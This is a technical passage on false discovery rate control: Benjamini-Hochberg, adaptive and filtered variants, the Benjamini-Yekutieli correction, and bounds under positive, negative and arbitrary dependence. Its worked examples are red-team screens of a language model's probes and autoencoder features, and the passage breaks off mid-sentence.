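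In an example from *The FDR-Linking Theorem* (Su, 2018), all the flaws have p-values of zero. The rule lists the true null with the smallest p-value, p, along with just enough flaws to justify including it, so that R is mp/α rounded up. If there are too few flaws for this, suppose that the rule leaves the null out. Every list is self-consistent, but a larger p brings in more flaws, so R rises with p. With 2,000 probes, 100 flaws and α = 0.05, this rule has an FDR of about 0.15, compared with 0.0475 for BH. A team does something similar if it keeps one surprising flag, deletes dull ones and checks only at the end that the surprising flag's p-value is still at most αR/m.

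Su's bound shows how bad a compliant rule can be. Suppose that the rule makes V ≥ 1 false rejections, and let p_(j) be the j-th smallest p-value among the true nulls. The largest rejected null p-value is at least p_(V), so p_(V) ≤ αR/m, and therefore

FDP = V/R ≤ αV/(m × p_(V)) ≤ π0α/S,

where S is the smallest value of m0 × p_(j)/j over all j. This S is the p-value that Simes proposed for testing whether a whole set of nulls is true. If the null p-values are independent and uniform, S is uniform as well. Since the FDP cannot exceed 1, the FDR is at most the average of the smaller of 1 and π0α/S, which gives

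FDR ≤ π0α + π0α × log(1/(π0α)) ≤ α + α × log(1/α),

with natural logarithms. At α = 0.05 the last expression is 0.20. The argument requires only that the true nulls are independent of one another, so the flaws may depend on them in any way.

The earlier bounds are looser. The 2015 paper's bound is α × log(1/α) + Cα, with C < 3, which is just under 0.30 at α = 0.05. The 2018 paper's bound is α + 2√α, or about 0.50 at the same α. Su also shows that the logarithm cannot be removed from the bound. A team that relies on self-consistency alone would have to run its rule at a level of about 0.0087 to guarantee an FDR of at most 5%, or 0.0205 to guarantee at most 10%.

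The logarithm comes from lists with a single false alarm. The 2018 paper proves a bound of about 2.41π0α when the FDP is counted as zero for any list with fewer than two false alarms. At α = 0.05, that bound is at most about 0.12. If the FDP is counted as zero for any list with fewer than ten false alarms, the factor falls to about 1.32.

### Estimating the number of true nulls

A team that knew π0 could run BH at level α/π0 and use the whole permitted FDR. Rules that estimate π0 or m0 from the data are called adaptive. Storey's estimator, which Ditzhaus and Janssen (2019), in *Dependence correction of multiple tests with applications to sparsity*, review along with several others, counts the p-values above a number λ that the team fixes in advance:

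m̂0 = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (1 − λ).

Real flaws seldom have p-values above λ, while a share 1 − λ of the true nulls do, so the number of p-values above λ can be used to calculate m̂0, an estimate of the number of true nulls. Storey's rule is BH with m̂0 in place of m, so its cutoffs are αk/m̂0, and it never rejects a p-value above λ. Storey, Taylor and Siegmund proved in 2004 that this rule keeps the FDR at or below α for any finite number of independent tests.

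The proof for self-consistent rules needs only a small change to give this result. As long as p_i is at or below λ, its exact value does not affect m̂0, so a true null adds at most α/m̂0 on average instead of α/m. Let N be the number of other true nulls with p-values above λ. Then m̂0 is at least (1 + N)/(1 − λ), and N has a binomial distribution with m0 − 1 trials and probability 1 − λ. The average of (1 − λ)/(1 + N) is (1 − λ^m0)/m0. Summing over the true nulls gives

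FDR ≤ α(1 − λ^m0).

The FDR of this rule, unlike that of BH, depends on how strong the flaws are. A flaw with a p-value above λ raises m̂0 and so lowers the cutoffs. The FDR is closest to α when every flaw is obvious enough to have a p-value below λ.

Benjamini, Krieger and Yekutieli (2006), in *Adaptive linear step-up procedures that control the false discovery rate*, use BH itself to estimate m0:

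1. Run BH at level α/(1 + α) and count the rejections, r.
2. If r is zero, reject nothing. If r equals m, reject everything.
3. Otherwise, estimate m0 by m − r and run BH again at level α/(1 + α) × m/(m − r).

This two-stage rule also keeps the FDR at or below α when the tests are independent. The table shows the approximate level at which each rule runs BH when α = 0.05 and all the flaws are obvious.

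| Rule | 2,000 probes, 100 flaws | 150 probes, 75 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| BH | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Storey, λ = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.097 |
| Storey, λ = 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| Two-stage | 0.050 | 0.098 |

In the larger screen, the two-stage rule has higher cutoffs than BH only if its first stage rejects at least 96 hypotheses. As with the optimal curve, the gain is worthwhile mainly in a second-stage screen.

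Storey's rule can be stricter than BH when the p-values come from counts of failures. The earlier probes had 50 answers each and a tolerated failure rate of 1%. A harmless probe at exactly that rate has no failures 60.5% of the time, which gives a p-value of 1. With λ = 0.5, the 1,900 harmless probes produce about 1,150 p-values above λ, so m̂0 is about 2,300, more than the total number of probes. This makes the cutoffs about 13% lower than those of BH. Randomised p-values would remove this problem.

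*Adaptive False Discovery Rate Control under Independence and Dependence* (Blanchard and Roquain, 2009) also proposes a step-up rule that needs no separate estimate. The rule's cutoff at rank k is the smaller of (1 − λ)αk/(m + 1 − k) and λ. For 2,000 probes with λ = α = 0.05, these cutoffs exceed the BH cutoffs from rank 102 on.

### Adaptive rules when the p-values move together

Suppose again that all the nulls are true and all m p-values are copies of one uniform number U. BH at 0.05 keeps its FDR at 0.05, but Storey's rule with λ = 1/2 does not. If U is at most 1/2, no p-value lies above λ, and the estimated number of true nulls is m̂0 = 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2, even though all m are true. The cutoff at rank m is the smaller of 0.05m/2 and λ, which is 1/2 when there are 20 or more hypotheses. With that many hypotheses, the rule rejects all of them whenever U is at most 1/2, so its FDR is 0.5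 at a nominal level of 0.05.

No screen has identical p-values throughout, but autoencoder features computed from the same prompts can rise and fall together, and so can probes that share a badly calibrated judge. In Blanchard and Roquain's simulations, Storey's rule with the usual λ = 1/2 was very unstable under dependence. Storey's rule with λ = α gave the best results overall among the rules that were robust enough to dependence. With identical p-values and λ = α = 0.05, it rejects everything only when U is at most 0.05, so the FDR is 0.05 again. The two-stage rule is also safe in this example, with an FDR of 0.048.

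A smaller λ also makes the estimate less variable in independent screens. With 1,900 uniform null p-values, m̂0 has a standard deviation of about 44 for λ = 0.5 and about 10 for λ = 0.05. But the estimate then includes more of the weaker flaws as nulls. If a test at 0.05 detects a flaw 80% of the time, 20 of 100 flaws have p-values above 0.05, which raises the estimate from about 1,901 to about 1,922.

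Ditzhaus and Janssen suggest another safeguard, keeping m̂0 above a fixed share C of m. With C = 0.9, the level never exceeds α/0.9, so in the example with identical p-values the FDR is at most 0.056 even with λ = 1/2. A red team that expects flaws in fewer than a tenth of its probes loses almost no power with this restriction.

### Filtering the flags

Suppose that 1,526 of the 2,000 probes concern weapons and that six of these detect real flaws. The other 474 concern topics such as tone, and 94 of them detect real flaws. If all the flaws are obvious, BH at 0.05 raises about 105 flags, five of them false. Four fifths of the probes with no real flaw to detect concern weapons, so about four of the five false alarms do too. If the team publishes only the weapons flags because they are the most striking, its list has about ten entries, of which about four are false.

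The short list is no longer self-consistent. BH's cutoff of about 0.0026 was for a list of 105 flags, but a self-consistent list of ten cannot contain a p-value above 0.00025.

Ditzhaus and Janssen warn that a team that can follow up only k results may lose control of the FDR if it picks the k smallest p-values from the BH list, even when the tests are independent. For instance, suppose each of the 100 flaws has a p-value of exactly 0.002. BH still flags all of them, along with about five harmless probes. But an average of 3.8 harmless probes have p-values below 0.002, and these come first in any shortlist, so a shortlist of ten is 38% false on average. This pattern is unusual. Flaws normally produce most of the very small p-values, and a shortlist by p-value is then more reliable than the full list.

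Removing duplicates is a more common risk. Suppose the 100 real flags come from ten flaws, with ten probes detecting each one, and the five false alarms are unrelated to one another. A team that keeps one flag from each set of duplicates publishes 15 flags, a third of them false. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, describe a similar effect in hierarchies of hypotheses, such as a catalogue of diseases. Researchers often keep only the most specific findings, but a specific hypothesis is more often a true null than the general one above it. In a small example from the paper, this filter doubles the false discovery proportion from 1/6 to 1/3. Familywise control does not have this problem, because removing entries from a list without false alarms cannot add one.

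Their remedy, Focused BH, takes the filter into account when it chooses the cutoff:

1. Fix the filter before looking at the data.
2. For each observed p-value t, collect all the hypotheses with p-values at or below t, apply the filter and count how many remain.
3. Estimate the FDP of the filtered list as mt divided by that count.
4. Take the largest t for which this estimate is at most α, and publish the filtered list for that t.

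In the example with duplicates, the filtered list has ten real flaws plus a few false alarms, so the cutoff falls from about 0.0026 to about 0.00026. The team still publishes the ten real flaws, but with an average of about 0.5 false alarms instead of five. In the weapons example, Focused BH publishes the six real flaws with about 0.3 false alarms. If the filter keeps the ten smallest p-values, the team can publish ten flags only if the largest of those p-values is at most 0.00025.

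Focused BH is self-consistent, because every published p-value is at most α/m times the number of published flags. The second condition, that the number of published flags never rises when a p-value rises, holds if the filter is monotonic. Katsevich and colleagues call a filter monotonic if lowering p-values or adding hypotheses to its input never shortens its output. Keeping one flag from each predefined group is monotonic, because a new flag either adds a group to the output or belongs to a group already represented. With a monotonic filter, the proof at the start of this section therefore bounds the false discovery rate by π0α. The result also extends to positively dependent tests.

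Some sensible filters are not monotonic. If a filter drops general findings once a more specific one is flagged, a single new flag may remove two old ones. For independent tests, Katsevich and colleagues prove that Focused BH still works with any filter that depends only on which hypotheses the team has flagged. A language model that merges similar flags can meet this requirement if it always gives the same output for the same set of flags and its input excludes the p-values and the sampled answers. The team has to run the model for several candidate cutoffs. The Focused BH cutoff is never above the BH cutoff, so the team can start from the BH list and shorten it one flag at a time until the estimate falls to α.

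The team may also want to show reviewers the flags that the filter removed. The unfiltered list at the Focused BH cutoff also has an FDR of at most α if the tests are independent and the length of the filter's output depends only on the set of flags. Focused BH loses some power because mt includes all the false alarms below the cutoff, even those that the filter would remove.

A team can weight the flags to give serious flaws more attention without hiding the rest. Blanchard and Roquain's 2008 theorem also covers a weighted FDR, which gives each hypothesis a weight and defines the FDP as the total weight of the false flags divided by the total weight of all flags. Let W be the total weight of all the hypotheses. The weighted version of BH finds the largest r for which the hypotheses with p-values at or below αr/W have a total weight of at least r, and rejects those hypotheses. If each weapons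 probe has weight 10 and each other probe has weight 1, the cutoff in the example is about 0.0005. The list still contains all 100 flaws, and the expected number of false alarms about weapons falls from four to about 0.8. False alarms then make up about 12% of the weapons flags, so the team would still need a separate analysis to guarantee 5% for that group.

### Filtering before the tests

The simplest way to get a reliable list of flags about weapons is to run BH on the weapons probes alone. This reduces m from 2,000 to 1,526, and the p-values are as valid as before because the team chose these probes by topic. With six obvious flaws and α = 0.05, the list has about 6.4 entries on average, of which 0.4 are false.

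A filter may also use data, as long as the information it uses is independent of the p-values of the true nulls. The remaining null p-values then have the same distribution as without the filter. Sample splitting is one way to ensure this independence.

When comparing two models, a team can filter probes without drawing extra samples. Suppose the team draws 50 answers per probe from an old model and 50 from a new one, each to a different prompt, and uses a permutation test to see whether the new model fails more often. The test shuffles the model labels but leaves the total number of failures unchanged, so its p-value is valid whatever that total is. The team can therefore drop probes with few total failures. This loses little, because five failures give a p-value of at least 0.028 even if all of them come from the new model. Among 2,000 probes, BH at 0.05 could flag such a result only if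 it flagged more than 1,100 probes in total. If the filter leaves 400 probes, the first BH cutoff rises from 0.000025 to 0.000125.

The same idea fails badly when the filter uses the same failure count as the p-value. Suppose a team tests one model, with 50 answers per probe and a tolerated rate of 1%, and drops every probe with fewer than three failures. If the model fails at exactly the tolerated rate on each of 2,000 probes, about 28 probes remain, all with p-values of 0.014 or less. BH with m = 28 compares the largest p-value with 0.05, so it flags all 28. Every flag is false, and the FDR is practically 1. If the team had kept m at 2,000, dropping the low-count probes would have done no harm, because BH at 0.05 would practically never have flagged them.

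### Choosing the level after seeing the results

A team may also adjust the level itself when a list looks too short or too long. Take a flawless model with independent, uniform p-values, for which BH at level x flags something with probability exactly x. The team looks at the BH lists at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and reports the lowest level at which BH flags anything. It then reports a list in 10% of screens, and every list is entirely false. It labels the list with 0.01 in 1% of all screens, with 0.05 in 4% and with 0.1 in 5%. The FDP divided by the reported level therefore averages

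0.01/0.01 + 0.04/0.05 + 0.05/0.1 = 2.3.

This average is at most 1 for a level fixed in advance, but it rises to 5.6 if the team can pick any level from 0.001 to 0.1.

The FDR itself is still bounded if the team fixes a highest level beforehand. A BH list at any lower level is also self-consistent at the highest one, so Su's bound for compliant rules covers it. If the highest level is 0.1, the FDR is at most 0.33. If the team commits to the three levels above, the FDR is at most 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.16, because the FDP of the reported list cannot exceed the sum of the FDPs of all three lists.

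A team that does not want to choose a level for its readers can publish each flag with the lowest level at which BH would include it. Readers who fixed a level beforehand can use these values to find their list, and the usual guarantee applies to it.

Other methods let a team choose the level freely after seeing the results, but they guarantee something different. In Su's inequality, FDP ≤ π0α/S, S does not depend on the level and is at or below 0.1 with probability at most 0.1. So with at least 90% probability, the BH lists at all levels simultaneously have an FDP of at most ten times their level. A team could look at every list, choose the one at 0.01 and state with 90% confidence that at most a tenth of its flags are false. Two papers from 2026, *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* and *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous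 data*, develop simultaneous bounds for other settings. Another version of BH uses e-values, which are measures of evidence whose expected value is at most one for a true null. It keeps the average ratio of the FDP to the chosen level at or below 1, however the team chooses that level.

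## What survives under arbitrary dependence

Probes are rarely independent. New answers cost money, so a team often scores the same 50 answers for several kinds of failure, or reuses one set of prompts across many probes. Definitions of failure also overlap. For example, an answer that insults the user is usually also rude. A shared judge can make probes dependent even when each has its own answers, because an error in the judge's estimated false positive rate affects all the p-values.

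Each p-value can still be valid in such a screen, but dependence changes how often several of them are small at once. When behaviours have overlapping definitions, their p-values tend to be small together. If a judge instead gives every answer exactly one label, an answer labelled a threat cannot also count as an insult, so a low p-value for one label tends to go with higher p-values for the others.

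### Positive dependence

BH keeps its bound under positive regression dependence on the subset of true nulls (PRDS). To define it, call a set D of possible p-value lists increasing if raising any p-value in one of its lists gives another list in D. The lists on which BH makes fewer than ten rejections form such a set, because raising a p-value never adds a rejection. PRDS requires that, for every true null i and every increasing set D,

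P((p_1, ..., p_m) is in D | p_i ≤ t) never falls as t rises.

Under this condition, the other p-values tend to be smaller when the p-value of a harmless probe is smaller. Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced the condition in a slightly stronger form, with p_i = t in place of p_i ≤ t. The flaws may depend on one another in any way.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* gives a short proof that BH keeps its bound:

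1. A true null i adds 1/k to the FDP when BH makes k rejections and p_i ≤ c_k. On average it therefore adds the sum over k of (1/k) × P(p_i ≤ c_k) × P(R = k | p_i ≤ c_k).
2. Since P(p_i ≤ c_k) is at most αk/m, this is at most α/m times the sum of the probabilities P(R = k | p_i ≤ c_k).
3. Each of these probabilities equals P(R ≤ k | p_i ≤ c_k) − P(R ≤ k − 1 | p_i ≤ c_k). The lists with R ≤ k − 1 form an increasing set, so under PRDS the subtracted term is at least P(R ≤ k − 1 | p_i ≤ c_(k−1)).
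4. After this replacement, neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is at most 1. Each true null adds at most α/m, so the FDR is at most π0α.

The same steps show that a step-up rule with other cutoffs c_k has FDR at most m0 times the largest value of c_k/k. The rule that doubles BH's cutoffs beyond rank 50 therefore has FDR at most 0.1π0 under PRDS, as under independence.

Comparisons with a shared baseline are a standard case of PRDS. Suppose a team tests whether each of 30 fine-tuned models fails more often than the same base model. If the base model happens to show few failures in its sample, all 30 look worse. Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that one-sided tests satisfy PRDS if the test statistics are jointly normal and no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other. They also cover tests that are linked only through one hidden quantity, if it shifts them all in the same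 direction. An estimated false positive rate for the judge fits this description, as long as the p-values allow for the error in the estimate.

The judge that gives each answer one label violates PRDS. Comparing every model with every other also violates it, although Benjamini and Yekutieli cite simulations in which BH still controlled the FDR. PRDS can also fail for two-sided tests of correlated features, and Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, proves that the FDR of BH can then exceed its target level. A team can seldom verify PRDS from its data. Ditzhaus and Janssen quote Guo and Rao's view that verifying it is almost impossible in genetics.

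### A bound for any cutoffs

A team that assumes nothing about dependence can still bound the FDR, as long as each p-value is valid. Take any step-up rule, set c_0 = 0, and divide the range from 0 to c_m into bands, with band k running from c_(k−1) to c_k. If the rule rejects a true null whose p-value lies in band k, that p-value is above c_(k−1), so the list must have at least k entries. The null therefore adds at most 1/k to the FDP. A uniform p-value lies in band k with probability c_k − c_(k−1), which gives

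FDR ≤ m0 × Σ (c_k − c_(k−1))/k, where the sum runs from k = 1 to m.

Benjamini and Yekutieli used this argument for BH. *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (Döhler, 2016) states the bound for any critical values. Conservative p-values can only lower it.

Under BH, every band has width α/m, so the sum is αH_m/m, where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, and the bound is π0αH_m. For 2,000 probes, H_m is about 8.18. A rule with one fixed cutoff t has a single band, and its bound is m0t. With the Bonferroni cutoff α/m, this bound is π0α, so Bonferroni needs no correction for dependence. For the doubled rule, the bands up to rank 50 have the BH width, band 51 covers the jump, and the later bands are twice as wide as under BH. The table gives the largest FDR for 2,000 probes over all possible numbers of flaws.

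| Rule | Independent tests | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni at 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| BH at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| BH at 0.05, doubled beyond rank 50 | 0.0975 | 0.64 |

The bound grows with m0, so it is largest for a model with no flaws. When the tests were independent, the worst case for the doubled rule was instead a model with 50 obvious flaws.

The argument uses only the fact that a rejected p-value is at most c_R, so it also covers step-down and intermediate rules, and the BH bound holds for every self-consistent rule. For independent tests, Blanchard and Roquain also assume that R never rises when a p-value rises, but their result for arbitrary dependence does not require it. A team that removes duplicates with an unpredictable filter can still rely on the bound π0αH_m, as long as every flag it publishes has a p-value of at most αR/m, where R is the number of published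 flags.

### The joint distribution that attains the bound

Guo and Rao (2008), in *On control of the false discovery rate under no assumption of dependency*, proved that the BH bound cannot be lowered, because some joint distribution attains it. Two true nulls are enough to see how. At α = 0.1, the BH cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10. Suppose the p-values behave as follows:

- With probability 0.10, one of the two, chosen at random, is below 0.05 and the other is above 0.10.
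- With probability 0.05, both are between 0.05 and 0.10.
- Otherwise, both are above 0.10.

Each p-value is below 0.05 with probability 0.05 and between 0.05 and 0.10 with probability 0.05, as a uniform p-value should be. But BH rejects at least one hypothesis with probability 0.15, which is α(1 + 1/2) for α = 0.10.

The same construction works for m true nulls. For each k from 1 to m, with probability α/k, choose k hypotheses at random, put their p-values in band k and all the others above α. A given p-value then lands in band k with probability α/k × k/m = α/m, as a uniform p-value should. BH flags exactly the k chosen hypotheses, all of them false alarms, so the FDR is the probability that BH flags anything, which is αH_m. For 2,000 probes at α = 0.05, BH produces an entirely false list in 41% of screens and flags nothing in the rest.

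This construction is very different from the Dirac-uniform configuration, which has obvious flaws and independent true nulls. The construction needs no flaws. If there are 100 flaws among the 2,000 probes, the FDR can still reach π0αH_m, or about 0.39, but only if some lists consist of just one or a few false alarms. BH must miss most or all of the flaws in those screens, though it can find all 100 in screens without false alarms. If the flaws have p-values of zero in every screen, any list with a false alarm has at least 101 entries, so the band argument limits the FDR to about 0.19.

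The true nulls also have to be coordinated very precisely. In a screen with 200 flags, all 200 flagged p-values lie between 0.004975 and 0.005, and none of the other 1,800 is below 0.05. A very small p-value always comes with a short list, where each false alarm is a larger share of the flags. PRDS rules this out, because under PRDS a smaller null p-value goes with a longer list.

Benjamini and Yekutieli call Hommel's distribution for the case without flaws "quite bizarre". Shared prompts or a badly calibrated judge are unlikely to sort p-values into the narrow bands it requires. Therefore, 0.41 is a poor estimate of BH's false discovery rate in a real screen, but it is the lowest bound that holds without assumptions about dependence.

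### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

Running BH at level α/H_m, known as the Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) procedure, guarantees an FDR of at most α under any dependence. With 2,000 probes and α = 0.05, that level is about 0.0061. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, and uses BY because it is suited to dependent tests.

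The correction reduces power only slightly when flaws are obvious, but greatly when a single test at 0.05 would catch each flaw 80% of the time. With 100 such flaws among 2,000 independent probes, BH at level 0.1 found about 34. The BY procedure found only about 8, roughly as many as Bonferroni, because its cutoff does not exceed Bonferroni's until the list has nine entries.

Exact p-values from counts need a smaller correction, because most bands contain no possible p-value. For the earlier probes with 50 answers and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, BH at 0.05 can flag a probe with six failures however many probes it flags in total. It can flag one with five, four or three failures only if it flags at least 6, 64 or 553 probes, respectively. A true null with five, four or three failures therefore adds at most 1/6, 1/64 or 1/553 to the FDP. Weighting these limits by the binomial probabilities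 and summing over the probes gives an FDR of at most 0.16 under any dependence between probes, instead of 0.41.

A team with such probes can run BH at 0.014 and still guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 5%. A probe with five failures is then flagged if at least 21 probes have five or more, whereas the BY procedure requires 48. The gain depends on the data. When Döhler applied a version of the BY procedure for discrete p-values to reports of amnesia for 2,446 drugs, the cutoffs were about 3.8 times as high as under the standard procedure, but the number of drugs flagged rose only from 19 to 21.

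Estimating the number of true nulls doesn't help here. Ditzhaus and Janssen extend the bound to cutoffs computed from the data. For Storey's rule with λ = 0.5 and an estimate kept between 0.9m and m, their correction for 2,000 tests is about 9.7 instead of 8.2. This 18% increase outweighs the estimate's benefit, which is to raise the cutoffs by at most 11%. According to Ditzhaus and Janssen, Guo and Rao reduced the correction by 20% to 30% for step-down rules, though these rules may also reject fewer hypotheses.

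### Choosing where to spend the correction

The BY procedure divides all the BH cutoffs by the same number. Blanchard and Roquain show that a team can distribute the loss differently. The team chooses non-negative weights ν_1, ..., ν_m that add up to 1 and uses the cutoffs

c_k = (α/m) × β(k), where β(k) = 1ν_1 + 2ν_2 + ... + kν_k.

The function β is called a shape function. Band k has width αkν_k/m, so it contributes αν_k/m to the sum in the general bound. These contributions add up to α/m, so the FDR is at most π0α for every choice of weights. Putting all the weight on rank 1 gives Bonferroni, and weights proportional to 1/k give the BY procedure.

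The table shows β(k), the cutoff at rank k as a multiple of the Bonferroni cutoff, for 2,000 probes. For plain BH, β(k) would be k.

| Weights | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on rank 1 (Bonferroni) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to 1/k (BY) | 0.12 | 1.2 | 12 | 61 |
| Proportional to 1/k up to rank 100, then zero | 0.19 | 1.9 | 19 | 19 |
| Equal on all ranks | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 63 |
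| Half on rank 1, half on rank 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

Ditzhaus and Janssen recommend the rule in the third row for screens with few real effects. A team that expects at most 100 flags seldom uses the cutoffs beyond the 100th, and holding the cutoff constant from there reduces the correction from 8.18 to 5.19. The list can still have more than 100 entries.

Concentrating the weights is risky. If the model has 60 flaws, each with a p-value of 0.0001, the rule in the last row flags none of them, because the list never reaches 100. The BY procedure flags all 60. No choice of weights is best for every model, and the team has to fix them before it sees the p-values. Blanchard and Roquain compare the weights to a prior belief about the length of the list. They admit that practitioners will probably keep using plain BH even where they cannot check its conditions.

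Although no divisor smaller than H_m is safe for BH in general, other rules can reject more than the BY procedure on some data. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) constructs one that never does worse under any dependence. Ramdas (2026), in *Anchored multiple testing*, gives a simpler construction. It exploits the fact that the BY procedure's bound is π0α, so a share 1 − π0 of the permitted FDR is unused:

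1. For each set S of hypotheses that might be the true nulls, compute the share of the BY list that lies in S and divide it by α. If every hypothesis in S is a true null, the average of this number is at most |S|/m, where |S| is the size of S.
2. Add (1 − |S|/m) times any e-value against S, for example one based on a second run at a looser level. The total is again an e-value.
3. Extend the BY list to the longest list whose share in S is at most α times this total, for every S.

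One of these sets is the actual set of true nulls, so the FDP of the longer list is at most α times an e-value, and the FDR is at most α. The gain is small when real flaws are rare. When Ramdas applied the same technique to BH in simulations with 100 independent tests, power rose from 89.5% to 94.9% with 90 real effects but did not rise with 10 or 50.

### Positive dependence among the true nulls only

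PRDS restricts how the true nulls depend on the flaws, about which a team usually knows least. Su removes this restriction. The inequality FDP ≤ π0α/S, introduced earlier for self-consistent rules, requires no assumption about dependence. Here S is the Simes p-value of the true nulls. Only its distribution matters, and S ≤ x exactly when BH at level x would flag something if the team ran it on the true nulls alone. Let FDR0(x) be the probability of this. Averaging the smaller of 1 and π0α/S gives the FDR-linking theorem:

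FDR ≤ π0α + π0α × ∫ FDR0(x)/x² dx, with the integral running from π0α to 1.

If the true nulls are positively dependent among themselves (PRDS), FDR0(x) is at most x. The integral is then at most log(1/(π0α)), so the FDR is at most α + α × log(1/α), the same bound derived earlier for independent nulls. This bound does not depend on the number of tests, and at α = 0.05 it is lower than the BY bound αH_m for any screen with more than 30 tests.

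The logarithmic factor comes from allowing any dependence between flaws and true nulls. In Su's worst case, the true nulls are independent of each other, but the flaws' p-values depend on the smallest null p-value in such a way that the list is just long enough to include it. Su also shows that the factor disappears if the flaws' p-values do not depend on the smallest null p-value.

The theorem is also useful when a team does not know the dependence among the true nulls but can reproduce it. Suppose the team compares two models with the sign-flip test, using the same random swaps for every feature. It can then record how often BH at each level x flags anything in the swapped data. If the swapped data have the same dependence among the true nulls as the real data, the team can use these frequencies for FDR0(x), with α in place of π0α, to bound the FDR of its own screen.

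### Negative dependence

When a judge gives each answer one label, the failure counts are negatively dependent. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, prove what they believe are the first bounds for BH under negative dependence. They assume only that the true nulls are weakly negatively dependent, meaning that for any group of true nulls and any t, the probability that all their p-values are at or below t is no higher than under independence. Counts of mutually exclusive labels meet this condition, as do models' scores in a round-robin tournament, where one model's win is another's loss.

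The argument starts with a flawless model. BH at level x flags something only if, for some k, at least k of the m p-values are at or below xk/m. There are C(m, k) groups of k hypotheses, and under negative dependence the p-values in any one group are all that small with probability at most (xk/m)^k. Summing C(m, k) × (xk/m)^k over all k gives at most x + 2x² + 6x³ for x up to 0.1. At x = 0.05 this bound is 0.056, so negative dependence can barely raise the FDR of BH on a flawless model.

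For a model with flaws, Chi and colleagues insert this result into the FDR-linking theorem and obtain

FDR ≤ α × (log(1/α) + 3.18).

At α = 0.05 the bound is 0.31. The large increase from 0.056 again comes from allowing the flaws' p-values to depend in any way on those of the true nulls. It is an open question whether the bound improves if all the p-values, including those of the flaws, are negatively dependent.

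The table compares the levels at which a team can run BH and guarantee an FDR of at most 5%.

| Assumption | 2,000 probes | 32,768 features |
|---|---|---|
| Independence or PRDS | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Positive dependence among true nulls | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| Weak negative dependence among true nulls | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| None | 0.0061 | 0.0046 |

For 2,000 probes, assuming negative dependence gains nothing over the BY procedure. Assuming positive dependence among the true nulls permits a level about 40% higher than BY's. Both assumptions help more in larger screens, because BY's correction factor, H_m, keeps growing with the number of probes m, while the corrections under these assumptions do not.

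A red team usually knows which of its probes share prompts, answers or calibration labels, even if it doesn't know how their results depend on one another. *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (2025) develops rules for this situation, using a graph that connects the p-values that may be dependent. The team can also redesign the screen so that every probe has its own prompts and answers and the p-values don't rely on shared calibration labels. The tests are then independent, and the team can run BH at 0.05 instead of 0.0061.

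## Correlated Gaussian tests

A team that screens autoencoder features cannot give every test its own prompts, because each prompt activates many features. Suppose the team compares the features' average activations on 2,000 deceptive requests and 2,000 ordinary ones. Each difference, divided by its standard error, roughly follows a normal distribution with variance 1, unless the feature is active on very few prompts. The mean is zero for a true null and nonzero for a flaw. If the deceptive requests are slightly longer, the averages of all features that respond to length shift together, so the test statistics are correlated. The tests are usually two-sided, so a statistic X has the p-value 2(1 − Φ(|X|)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

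PRDS, the positive dependence under which BH keeps its bound, can fail for two-sided tests because their p-values ignore the sign of the statistic. Suppose the statistic of a true null is positively correlated with that of a flaw whose mean is positive. If the null's statistic is 3 by chance, the flaw's statistic tends to be higher and its p-value smaller. If the null's statistic is −3, its p-value is the same, but the flaw's statistic tends to be lower and its p-value larger. A small null p-value can therefore come with a shorter list of discoveries, in which one false alarm is a larger share.

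Without PRDS, the team can still use the bound π0αH_m, which holds under any dependence. For 32,768 features and α = 0.05, it allows an FDR of up to 0.55.

### The belief that BH needs no correction

For about twenty years, most statisticians who studied the question believed that BH keeps the FDR of two-sided normal tests at or below α, whatever the correlation matrix. Dobriban (2026) recounts the evidence in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*. Reiner-Benaim supported the belief in 2007 with upper bounds, simulations and an analysis of small numbers of tests. Kim and van de Wiel added extensive simulations in 2008. Benjamini, in an influential 2010 review, called the evidence "convincing" and "simutheoretical", but noted that nobody had a complete proof. Sarkar wrote in 2023 that finding one "seems an urgent and important undertaking". Meanwhile, several researchers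 developed modified versions of BH for which they could prove FDR control.

In July 2026 Dobriban showed that the conjecture is false, using a proof from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Pro. Dobriban gave the model only the definition of BH and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. After about 90 minutes it returned a counterexample, a proof and the code for a numerical certificate, all of which Dobriban checked.

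### A common factor that weakens the flaws

The counterexample uses BH at level 0.01. Each test statistic is the sum of a mean, a loading times a single standard normal factor Z shared by all the statistics, and independent normal noise that brings the total variance to 1.

| Group | Share of tests | Mean | Loading on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True nulls | 96% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Weaker flaws | 1% | 2.4 | −0.3 |
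| Stronger flaws | 3% | 4.4 | −0.72 |

The correlations are modest, at 0.09 between two nulls and about −0.22 between a null and a stronger flaw. If the tests were independent, the FDR would be 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096. In this model, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 once the number of tests is large enough.

This happens because the tests are independent once Z is fixed at some value z. In a very large screen, the share of p-values below any given cutoff then hardly varies, so BH's cutoff is almost fixed for each z. The table gives the limits for three values of z.

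| Z | Mean of the nulls | Mean of the stronger flaws | BH's p-value cutoff | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.6 | 5.84 | 0.00033 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.40 | 0.00027 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.96 | 0.0000004 | 3.4% |

The increase in the FDR arises as follows:

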